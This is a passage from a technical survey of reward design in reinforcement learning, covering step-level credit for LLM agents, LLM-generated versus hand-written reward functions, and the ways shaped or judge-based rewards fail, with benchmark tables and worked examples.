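The scaling argument concerns the signal-to-noise ratio of a training update, which is the size of the average update divided by its random variation. Suppose a task has n points, and the model reaches each point with probability p after reaching those it depends on. With only a final-answer reward, the ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). Averaging over N attempts raises the ratio by a factor of √N, so the number of attempts needed for a given ratio grows in proportion to (1/p)ⁿ.

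For p = 0.8, lengthening a task from 10 points to 50 has these effects, ignoring constant factors:

| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | p^(n/2) | About 7,500 times as many |
| Share of points reached, credited to the whole attempt | 1/√n | 5 times as many |
| Points credited to each turn, each point depending on all earlier ones | Constant | The same |
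| Points credited to each turn, all points independent | √n | A fifth as many |

Other patterns of dependence can do worse than the last two rows. The theorem also assumes that the software recognises every point correctly.

Fu and colleagues give the example of a simulated task in which an agent needed more than 12 million samples to see one success. A model that had to succeed at all 73 points of a task, with a 0.8 chance at each, would face about the same odds.

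They then trained small Qwen3 language models on two artificial tasks, a series of separate arithmetic puzzles and a series of matrix operations in which each operation used the previous result. The final-answer reward required every part to be correct. Point matching's advantage over this reward grew with task length, and grew faster for the separate puzzles, as the theory predicts.

A third task, GSM-Infinite, consists of generated word problems whose length the researchers can set. The software that generates a problem also supplies its true reasoning points. These are the success rates after 400 million training tokens:

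| Method | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| GRPO, final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Verifree | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Process rewards | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Point matching, whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Point matching, by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Segment rewards had an advantage only on the longer problems. On the shortest ones, they did slightly worse than GRPO and much worse than Verifree, which rewards reasoning that makes the reference solution more probable. The process rewards were at a disadvantage because their judge rated the logic of each segment in isolation, while the point-matching judge also received everything before the segment.

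Point matching also needed careful settings. On the longest problems, its success rate fell from 19.1% to 6.3% when Fu and colleagues removed the final-answer reward, and to 7.1% when they divided by the standard deviation, as GRPO does.

The hardest test used 382 mathematical problems that the model had failed 16 times in a row. With final-answer rewards, only about 0.2% of attempts gave GRPO a learning signal, compared with about 95% for point matching. The model was trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens and tested with four times as many. It succeeded in 3.5% of attempts with point matching, 0.9% with process rewards and 0.4% with GRPO, and the GRPO result was no better than before training. The best competing method, which starts some attempts from part of the reference solution, reached 1.2%.

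The benefit was much smaller on problems the model could already sometimes solve. On one set of test problems, point matching scored 45.9% and GRPO 44.1%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, GRPO scored higher, 56.0% to 53.5%. Training the model to copy the reference solutions cut its AIME score from 51.0% to 9.8%, so using the solutions to reward the model's own attempts was much safer than imitation.

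The rubric is an extra source of error, though apparently a small one on GSM-Infinite, where four language models each recovered at least 94% of the true points. Fu and colleagues leave tests on longer agent tasks, such as programming, to future work.

### Measuring how predictable the answer becomes

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, July 2026) needs only the correct final answer, not a full solution. It keeps a frozen copy of the language model from before training. After each tool result, it calculates the probability that the frozen model assigns to the correct answer, given the transcript so far. A search that finds useful evidence should raise this probability. The frozen model does not have to evaluate the agent's work.

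Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token of the correct answer. It is 0 if the model is certain of the answer and negative otherwise. The remaining gap d, the value V of the transcript and the credit δ for one tool call are

d = 0.1 − ℓ

V = ln(d at the start ÷ d now)

δ = V after the call − V before it = ln(d before ÷ d after)

Suppose the gap starts at 5 and is 2.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 1 after four successive calls. The credits are 0.69, 0, 1.61 and −0.69. They sum to 1.61, or ln(5 ÷ 1), which depends only on the first and last gaps. Useless calls therefore can't increase the total.

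The logarithm measures progress relative to the remaining gap, so reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1, which halves it, counts for much more than reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0. In a test with the smaller of two Qwen3 models, the logarithmic version scored 35.5%, compared with 32.4% for a version that rewarded the plain change in log-probability.

A search often returns only links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore averages each call's credit with those of the next two calls, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. In the example, the second call changed nothing itself but gets 0.35 because the third call found something. A pointless call just before a discovery would get the same credit, so the protection against padding applies only to the one-step credits.

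Calls near the end of an attempt also receive a share of the GRPO advantage. The advantage for the tokens of a tool call is then

A = GRPO advantage + 0.2 × turn credit

The final answer therefore still counts for every turn. When all attempts in a group fail, the GRPO advantage is zero, but the turn credits still differ between useful and harmful calls.

In one training example from Tao and colleagues, the question asked where a Nepali boxer had lost to a Filipino Olympian. The first search earned 0.88, opening a match report that named the venue earned 5.86, and searching that page to confirm the name earned 0.00. In a failed attempt at another question, the agent had to count how many of three women shared a surname. It had already gathered strong evidence for the correct answer, 2, when it searched an incomplete page for "Bush" and found no match. That search earned −4.05. The agent took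 the result as proof that none of the women had the name and answered 0.

The credit can still be misleading. It measures how well the frozen model can predict the answer, so a page that mentions the right name in another context could earn a false positive reward. The method also suits short answers better than long ones. Tao and colleagues doubt that it would work as well for code changes across several files, where many different outputs could be correct.

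They trained agents on artificial questions that require evidence from several documents, using tools to search, open pages and find text on a page. The agents could make up to 60 tool calls. The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents. The average below also includes three benchmarks on the open web:

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B model | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B model | Four-test average, 4B | Four-test average, 30B |
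|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.2 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 36.4 | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 42.6 | 34.0 | 38.1 |

GRPO alone achieved most of the rise from 7.2 to 35.6 that the abstract emphasises. Adding turn credits raised each model's score on BrowseComp-Plus by about six more points. With the larger model, a variant of GRPO called GSPO reached 39.7, about three points below the score with turn credits. The comparison isolates the effect of the training signal well because the methods shared the same starting models, tools, training questions and final-answer reward.

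Giving the turn credits too much weight lowered the smaller model's score to 31.1, and looking too far ahead lowered it to 28.9, below GRPO's score. These tests used single training runs, so small differences between them mean little.

TRACE and point matching were both tested on final answers rather than on their step rewards. This avoids the risk, described in *The Horizon Gap*, that the training and evaluation signals mismeasure progress in the same way.

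### Redistributing the final reward

Some methods give different credit to different turns without a rubric, a process reward model or any other outside source of knowledge. They only redistribute the final reward, so they don't help when every attempt fails.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, show the model a successful outcome after the attempt and measure the probability it then assigns to each action it took. Actions more probable than the attempt's average get more of the reward. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from GRPO's 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

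Another method, GiGPO, compares the actions that different attempts took in the same situation. Tao and colleagues tested it alongside TRACE. On BrowseComp-Plus, it scored 27.7 with the smaller model and 33.0 with the larger one, below both GRPO and TRACE, possibly because search agents seldom reach exactly the same situation twice, which leaves GiGPO few actions to compare.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result for GiGPO. GiGPO scored 38.2% to GRPO's 33.3% with a 32-billion-parameter model, but 26.1% to GRPO's 27.7% with an 8-billion-parameter one. In the paper's own method, the agent writes a summary whenever its transcript grows too long and cites the turns that mattered. Cited turns get extra credit if the attempt succeeds. Because an agent could cite everything, the software also compares similar turns across attempts. It removes the extra credit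 from turns that both successful and failed attempts cite, and increases the penalty for turns that only failed attempts cite repeatedly.

This method reached 47.0% with the larger model and 40.6% with the smaller one. Part of the gain over GRPO comes from the summaries, since a method with summaries but no turn-level credit reached 36.9% and 32.1%. Citing random turns instead of the ones the agent chose gave 38.6% and 32.5%, so the agent's choice mattered.

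These scores can't be compared directly with those for TRACE, although both come from BrowseComp-Plus. Yin and colleagues trained on 747 of the benchmark's questions and tested on the other 83, whereas TRACE used separate artificial questions for training. The models and answer-checking methods also differed.

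## Comparisons with rewards designed by hand

Papers on automatic reward design often use a reward written by a person as the baseline. The significance of beating it depends on how good people are at writing rewards, how many attempts they had and what information they could use.

### How people write rewards

Most people design rewards by trial and error. Ma and colleagues put the share at 92%, a figure from a survey of 24 practitioners in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports trial and error in all eight self-driving publications whose authors described their process. These authors added up several weighted terms, then changed the terms or weights until the agent learned a satisfactory policy.

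Ma and colleagues also cite the survey as showing that 89% of practitioners called their own rewards suboptimal. Respondents answered a slightly different question, whether they had observed suboptimal behaviour after training. Four of the 24 said no, so at most 83% could have said yes. Seven had changed a reward because the agent was exploiting a loophole.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, design a reward in an hour. The task was a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or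 not and thirsty or not.

Participants who designed rewards by hand tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Almost all (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse one. In 53% of cases, the final reward was invalid, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, the best policy for that reward was not the best policy for the task.

One participant set the reward to 1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 when it was both, and 0.3 when it was hungry but not thirsty. The best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent gets there without becoming thirsty. It earns 9 × 0.3 on the way, about 10 while it eats for ten steps, and −9 on the way back. The round trip earns 3.7 in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while drinking earns 0.3 per step. The values rank the states sensibly,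 but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time. Most participants (83%) set values by ranking states this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count this as overfitting a reward to a learning algorithm. The test is harsh, because a participant may never have used the algorithm with which the rejected reward did better.

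### What a fair comparison holds equal

In a fair comparison, both rewards get the same number of training runs, the same access to the success measure, the same information about the environment and an equally well-tuned learner. None of the comparisons with hand-written rewards in this section meets all four conditions.

Eureka and human designers differ most in how many rewards they try. Eureka generates 400 candidates per task, while participants in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four in an hour. The specialists who wrote the benchmark rewards may have tried far more than four.

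*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests how much access to the success measure helps by comparing two search methods that differ only in how they rank candidate rewards. ERA-S ranks them by the reference reward supplied with the benchmark, and ERA-U by a vision-language model's ratings of the trained behaviour. Over 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, ahead of six published methods. Access to the success measure clearly helps, but a good search can largely make up for not having it.

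The measure used to compare rewards also has to reflect how well a policy does the task. On the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. A generated reward may therefore score higher on such a measure only because it trains policies that exploit the measure better.

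Either kind of reward can have an advantage in the information it uses. In Müller and Kudenko's tests of VLM-PBRS, only the hand-written rewards used exact positions. Meta-World supplies its own hand-written rewards, but Müller and Kudenko wrote a simple one for the simulated kitchen, the sum of the negative distances from gripper to handle and from object to target.

How well a reward works can depend heavily on the learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards for their grid world and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order). They then trained four algorithms on each of 107 rewards written by participants. The correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one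 reward, a neural-network version of Q-learning called DDQN scored 232,055, while A2C, a relative of PPO, scored 107. When they repeated this test with 30 new runs, the gap was smaller but still large.

A benchmark's training settings usually favour the reward that comes with it, as in the Eureka tests. An automatic search has a similar advantage because it tests every candidate reward with the learner used in the final comparison. Training several learners on each reward would show how much of one reward's lead depends on the choice of learner.

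Readers also need enough detail to check these conditions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* closely examined ten self-driving papers and found that only one fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

### Trial, diagnosis and rewriting

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (May 2026, revised in October) compares generated and hand-written rewards in 13 environments. Nine are MiniGrid puzzles, two require a simulated arm to reach a point, and two involve a running or hopping robot. The team trained every agent with PPO, in ten runs per condition for most results, and compared five conditions: the environment's own reward alone, a reward that the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one attempt, a reward that the model revised after short trials, a hand-written shaping reward, and random network distillation (RND), a novelty bonus. The generated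 functions add bonuses to the task reward, but these bonuses generally aren't potential differences, so the invariance theorem doesn't cover them.

In MiniGrid, the revision loop works as follows:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and writes a reward function. The function can use facts about each step, such as the agent's position, what it is carrying and a short text about what has just happened.
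2. PPO trains an agent on this reward for 500 episodes.
3. The software checks the trial against fixed rules. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggers a warning of reward hacking. An average reward below 0.1 with a success rate below 10% triggers a warning that the shaping is too weak.
4. The model receives its code, the results, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, and rewrites the function.
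5. After three trials, or sooner if success reaches 95%, the software discards the trial agents and trains a new one on the final reward for 3,000 episodes.

In one DoorKey-8×8 run, the first version of the reward function gave 0.2 for taking the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key in front of a closed door. Waiting there for 100 steps therefore earned 1, four times the reward for opening the door. The trial agent succeeded in 29% of episodes. The second version removed the reward for waiting and added a bonus for crossing more of the grid, which raised success to 67%. A third version reached 78%. The final version removed the bonuses for crossing the grid, penalised long periods without movement, and led to 99% success in full training.

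### Results in 13 environments

The figures are success rates in the last 100 training episodes, except for the two walking robots, where they are average returns:

| Environment | No shaping | One attempt | Revised | Hand-written | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 13.2% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% | 10.4% |
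| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% | 52.3% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% | 6.1% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| MultiRoom | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reacher | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% | 67.5% |
| FetchReach | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
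| HalfCheetah | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,215 | 2,287 | 1,580 |
| Hopper | 453 | 485 | 472 | 462 | 549 |

The hand-written reward performed best on DoorKey-8×8, by a narrow margin. The revised code performed best by a wide margin on KeyCorridor, where the agent has to find a key in one room to reach an object locked in another. On FourRooms and LavaGap, agents did best without any shaping, although the hand-written reward was about one point behind on LavaGap. Both tasks mainly require walking to a goal, so they have few subgoals to reward.

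Code written in one attempt was unreliable. Its success rate on DoorKey-8×8 averaged 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points, so most runs ended close to either 0% or 100%. To find out why, the team trained an agent with every combination of five generated functions and five random seeds. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success.

The RND column shows why the learner should be tuned for each condition. The team fixed the weight of the novelty bonus at 0.1. In a later test, RND solved DoorKey-5×5 in every run with a weight of 0.01, but it did not solve the 8×8 version with any weight they tried.

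### Three ways the generated code failed

Reward flooding occurs when small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. One function for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 for each move forward, so fifty moves added up to 1, more than the agent could get for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles, as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle did, and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

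Some functions used the interface incorrectly. MiniGrid numbers its actions, with 0 for turning left and 2 for moving forward, and the model sometimes got the numbers wrong or relied on data fields that the documentation did not mention. When the prompt fully described the interface, every initial and final function passed the checks for such errors. The errors were therefore due to missing information in the prompt rather than a fixed limit of language models.

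Bonuses could also be too small to guide the agent. This was rare, and the team found it hard to distinguish from an ordinary training failure.

The diagnostic rules make mistakes too. The running and hopping robots have no success signal, so their recorded success rate is always zero, while their average reward is around 2,000. The software therefore warned of reward hacking after every trial, and the model responded by removing useful terms. On Hopper, the revised rewards led to a return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained without shaping for the same total number of episodes. Rules based on the trend in returns stopped the false alarms but didn't make the method better than a single attempt. Even on KeyCorridor, switching off the reward-hacking rule raised success from 71% to 100%, though with only three runs.

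### Where the improvement came from

Revision gives the model more attempts, more information and more training data than a single attempt. The team separated these advantages in further tests:

| Method | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One attempt, with as many training episodes as revision | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three separate attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
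| Revision with success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision with these numbers and the fixed list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Full method, including warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Asking the model to try again with only the numbers helped little on DoorKey and not at all on KeyCorridor. Adding the fixed list, which is the same for every task and trial, recovered about two thirds of the lost performance on DoorKey and four fifths on KeyCorridor. The remaining gaps of 10 and 16 points could be due to chance. On DoorKey, one run with the list reached only 1%, which accounts for nearly all the gap, and the other nine averaged 97%.

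Most of the benefit may therefore come from advice that the model could have received before its first attempt. To test this, the team put similar advice and the full interface description into the first prompt. The one-attempt reward and the revisions then started from the same code:

| Model | Task | One attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
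| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Five of the six averages rose after revision, but none of the differences is statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. Significance was hard to reach with only ten runs per row. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, for example, revision helped in four runs and made no difference in six. With four changes in the same direction, the lowest p-value this test can produce is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, which the correction multiplies by six to 0.75. Revision may still help, especially for strong models on harder tasks.

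Diagnosis also had no clear advantage over plain selection. In another test with Haiku 4.5, the model wrote two rewards and revised the better one twice without any warnings, and the software kept the best of the four. This method used as many model calls and episodes as the diagnostic method and averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnosis, though these differences could also be due to chance.

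The drop on KeyCorridor matters most for the comparison with hand-written rewards. The same model and the same kind of loop reached 86.7% with the original prompt but 46.5% with the more complete one, and a five-run repeat of the original method reached 55.2%. All three figures are above the hand-written reward's 29.2%, but the size of the lead is very uncertain. None of the paper's 12 main significance tests involves the hand-written reward. The team also gave extra training to agents without shaping and to those with code written in one attempt, but does not report doing the same for agents with the hand-written reward.

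### When each side wins

The four comparisons gave each side different advantages:

| Comparison | Generated against hand-written | Helped the generated reward | Helped the hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (Eureka) | Equal or better on 24 of 29 tasks | Up to 400 candidates, selected by the success measure | Learner tuned for it |
| Klissarov and colleagues (preference labels) | 89.9 against 86.3 on average | Extra training of the image judge | Exact positions in the robot tasks |
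| Müller and Kudenko (VLM-PBRS) | Better at pressing a button, worse at opening a drawer or door | Potential form, which limits the harm from wrong labels | Exact positions, available from the first step |
| *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (revised code) | 97.6% against 100% on DoorKey-8×8, 86.7% against 29.2% on KeyCorridor | Up to three revisions informed by the success rate | Obvious subgoals on DoorKey |

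Generated rewards do best when software can measure success, trial runs need little computation and the simulator exposes the variables that matter. The language model need not cost much. The 466 calls recorded for *When LLM Reward Design Fails* cost about $9.49, not counting the computation for training agents. Generated rewards also have more room to improve on hand-written ones that are weak. Ma and colleagues found that the harder the task, the less Eureka's rewards resembled the human ones, and they suggest that people's rewards for hard tasks are further from the best possible.

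Rewards designed by hand work better when a few events determine success and code can detect them exactly, as in DoorKey, or when the alternative depends on a model that misjudges images, as it did for the drawer and the door. They are also safer when generated rewards can't be tested first, because a generated function can make an easy task harder. On DoorKey-5×5, which agents solve without shaping, a reward function generated in one attempt lowered success from 99.8% to 85.3%.

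A better reward is not enough for some tasks. Hopper agents gained far more from 600 extra training episodes than from any of the shaping rewards, and no condition scored above 1% on MultiRoom or BlockedUnlockPickup.

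## How knowledge-derived rewards fail and what repairs them

An intermediate reward can fail because it goes to steps that made no progress, because it changes while the agent is learning, or because the knowledge behind it is wrong. A capable learner can also find weaknesses in a judge that looked accurate in tests. Each problem has its own repairs, but some repairs make another problem worse.

### False positives when progress is rare

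Suppose a judge rewards 90% of the steps that make real progress and wrongly rewards 2% of all other steps. If one step in 1,000 makes real progress, then 100,000 steps contain 100 real advances and 99,900 other steps:

correct rewards: 0.90 × 100 = 90

false positive rewards: 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998

About 96% of the rewards are false, although the judge is right about 98% of the steps. Catching every real advance would lower the false share only to 95%, while cutting the rate at which the judge wrongly rewards other steps from 2% to 0.1% would lower it to 53%. A stricter judge usually misses more real advances, but even if it caught only half of them at that 0.1% error rate, the false share would still fall to 67%.

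As the agent improves, false positives make up a smaller share of the rewards. Once one step in 20 makes real progress, they account for 30% of the original judge's rewards. They therefore do the most damage early in training, when the agent most needs guidance.

The damage also depends on where the errors occur. If they are scattered at random, every step earns an extra 0.02 on average. This adds noise and makes longer episodes worth more, but it doesn't favour any particular place. If the judge always makes the same mistake in the same place, the agent can learn to go there.

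In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found such repeatable mistakes in rewards based on embedding similarity. They gave agents a written walkthrough of each task and rewarded behaviour whose embedding was close to that of the current instruction. These embeddings depend heavily on shared words, so "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" can have similar embeddings although they lead to different states. Similarity scores also stayed high when the researchers swapped the order of two recorded actions, left one out, or negated the instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

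The researchers trained agents with PPO and several extra rewards. These are the scores for a version that judges only the current image (higher is better):

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Repaired similarity | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
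| Repaired similarity and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The unrepaired similarity reward did worse than no extra reward in all three environments. To find out which errors mattered most, Huang and colleagues introduced errors into an error-free reward. Removing some of the subgoal rewards did less harm than adding one-time rewards of 0.1 at the same percentage of places on the map. This comparison is uneven because a map has many more places than subgoals. But in the later RoboStep experiments, wrong acceptances were also much more harmful than wrong rejections at equal error rates.

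The repair has three parts. The agent receives a reward only if the similarity passes a threshold, which the researchers set using correct examples. It can earn the reward for each instruction only once. The reward is also smaller if the judge detects that instruction often:

reward = 1 − p

where p is the share of steps on which the previous policy appeared to fulfil the instruction. If the judge detected "climb the ladder" on 30% of steps, the reward would be 0.7.

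The novelty bonus alone is a harder baseline to beat than the unrepaired reward, which Huang and colleagues emphasise in their comparisons. Adding the repaired reward to the novelty bonus raised the score considerably in Montezuma's Revenge and slightly in MiniGrid. In Crafter, it nearly halved the score, and the agent did worse than with no extra reward. With the threshold and one-time limit alone, the agent had scored 10.7 in Crafter, and adding the reduction for frequent detections lowered this to 8.0. That reduction shrinks the reward for any frequent event, even a real and useful one.

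### Withholding uncertain rewards

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a confidence threshold to estimates of a robot's progress. The model compares a clip of five frames from the robot's attempt with every clip in one successful recording. The position of the best match gives the robot's progress, so a match halfway through the recording means a progress of 0.5. The robot earns a reward of 1 only if the match is confident enough and its progress exceeds the previous maximum. Comparing the recording with itself sets the threshold for each clip.

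One comparison used a successful and a failed attempt at folding cloth. With the threshold, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one. Without it, the failed attempt earned 1.89 times as much. Four other progress models, which used the same rule for new maximums but no threshold, gave the failed attempt 82% to 97% of the successful one's reward. A single pair of attempts is only an illustration, but removing the threshold also slowed learning on two simulated tasks with five training runs each.

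Setting the threshold too high withheld rewards for real progress. A confident but wrong match can also stop rewards for a long time, because the progress estimate never falls. If the robot's first fold is wrongly matched to a clip at 0.9 progress, the robot earns one undeserved reward and then nothing for the real work between 0.2 and 0.9.

*MARVL* (2026) uses the agent's early behaviour to set the threshold. Irrelevant actions often earn small, steady similarity scores, so the method collects scores from the first 10,000 steps and takes a chosen quantile as the level of background noise. It then passes each score through a steep sigmoid centred on that level. This removes the errors that are common at the start, but the agent may meet different ones after it learns to move elsewhere.

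Thresholds also help when a model judges whole attempts. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model whether robots had succeeded, and checked 40 of its answers by hand. The model accepted 8 of the 18 failed attempts as successes. Accepting an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these errors.

A threshold can remove only errors that the judge makes with low confidence. According to *Robometer* (2026), RoboReward often gave high rewards during online training while the robot was doing the wrong task. A stricter threshold would let most of those scores through, so fixing such errors requires better training data.

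### Rewards that change during training

A reward changes during training if its judge is still learning or if someone revises the instructions. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues measured how such changes affect teams of three agents in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Five hand-written features describe each state, including how close the agents are to their targets and how spread out they are. A small language model turns a person's instruction into a weight between 0 and 5 for each feature, and the potential is the weighted sum of the features.

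In the main task, each agent must cover a different landmark. In the second task, agents must cooperate to collect food, and in the third they fight a small battle from the game StarCraft II. The figures are average success rates over five training runs:

| Weights | Landmarks | Food | Battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4% | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| Rewritten every episode | 15.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
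| Fixed within each phase of training | 84.1% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| Smoothed | 86.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

Rewriting the weights ruined learning in the landmark task, although the shaping reward was only about 5% as large as the task reward. Keddouri and colleagues partly blame the way the algorithm reuses old experience, which is the more convincing of their two explanations. The other is that the telescoping sum breaks down, but the weights changed only between episodes, so the sum still telescopes within each one.

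The algorithm, QMIX, keeps the last 5,000 episodes in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Each stored move keeps the reward that the software calculated when the move happened. Suppose that in the earlier DoorKey example, the potential for holding the key rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The buffer may then contain old moves in which the agent dropped the key, with a reward of −0.3, and new pickups with a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. In these samples, a pickup followed by a drop appears to earn

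0.45 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.18

so the loop looks profitable, although it earns nothing under either version of the potential. Recomputing both rewards with the current potential changes the drop to −0.5, and the loop earns 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 again.

Recomputing requires storing the states, or at least their features, and evaluating the potential again for every sampled move. That would take little computation with five features and a weighted sum, but much more with a large vision-language model. Bahrpeyma points out that even when recomputing makes all the stored rewards agree, each new potential still gives the agent a new set of values to learn. Storing the original potentials with each move preserves the reward that the agent received, but a random sample then mixes rewards from old and new potentials. Bahrpeyma found no controlled experiment that compares these options. PPO avoids outdated rewards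 because it discards its experience after each update, but its value estimates can still lag behind a changing reward.

Keddouri and colleagues did not recompute rewards. They slowed the changes instead:

new weight = 0.2 × requested weight + 0.8 × previous weight

If an instruction raises a weight from 1 to 5, the smoothed weight reaches 1.8 after one episode, 3.7 after five and 4.6 after ten. Ten episodes are few compared with a buffer of 5,000, so smoothing hardly reduces the number of outdated rewards after a new instruction. It probably helped mainly by averaging out random variation in the language model's answers between episodes.

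Smoothing delays the response to new instructions, and the amount of smoothing needs tuning. In single training runs on the landmark task, final success was 86% with a smoothing factor of 0.2, 42% with 0.1 and 57.5% with 0.3. Freezing the weights for a whole phase prevents changes within the phase but causes a sudden jump when it ends.

The collapse also depended on the task and the algorithm. In the food task, agents almost never succeeded without shaping, but they learned even when the shaping changed constantly. With VDN, a simpler algorithm than QMIX, rewriting the weights in the landmark task reduced success only from 80.0% to 75.2%. Rewriting the weights every episode was a deliberately extreme test, and the study did not vary the buffer size, which would have shown how much the outdated rewards mattered.

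Changing the reward weights later in training can also be harmful. The researchers took a team that succeeded 80% of the time and trained it for another 5,000 episodes with new, fixed reward weights. Success fell below 1% with each of three instructions. The researchers attribute this to the new reward, but they report no comparison run with the old weights, so the additional training itself may have been unstable.

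### Unnecessary subgoals and missed shortcuts

A reward can be accurate, stable and still based on a bad plan. Suppose the wall in a DoorKey grid has a gap that the designer doesn't know about. The route through the gap takes four moves and is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. The route through the door takes six and is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590. Now add a bonus of 0.3 for picking up the key, which the agent can earn only once and reaches on its second move. The door route is then worth

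0.590 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.860

and the agent prefers to fetch a key it doesn't need. Limiting a bonus to one payment prevents loops, but not unnecessary detours.

When the goal reward is 1, any bonus above 0.154 makes the agent prefer the door route to the gap route. Doubling the goal reward makes the gap route worth 1.458 and the door route 1.451, so the agent prefers the gap again. Zhai and colleagues' maze learners also took the shorter route after a large increase in the goal reward. But how large the goal reward must be depends on the lengths of the routes, so a designer who doesn't know about the shortcut can't calculate it.

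A milestone reward larger than the goal reward causes a worse problem. If opening the door on the fourth move earned 2, the discounted value of that reward alone would be 1.458, twice the value of reaching the goal through the gap. The agent would open the door even if it then had no time left to reach the goal.

Potential-based shaping avoids both errors in the agent's final preference between the routes. With potentials of 0.3 for the key, 0.6 for the open door, and 0 at the start and the goal, the shaping rewards on each route sum to zero, so the gap route is still worth 0.729 and the door route 0.590.

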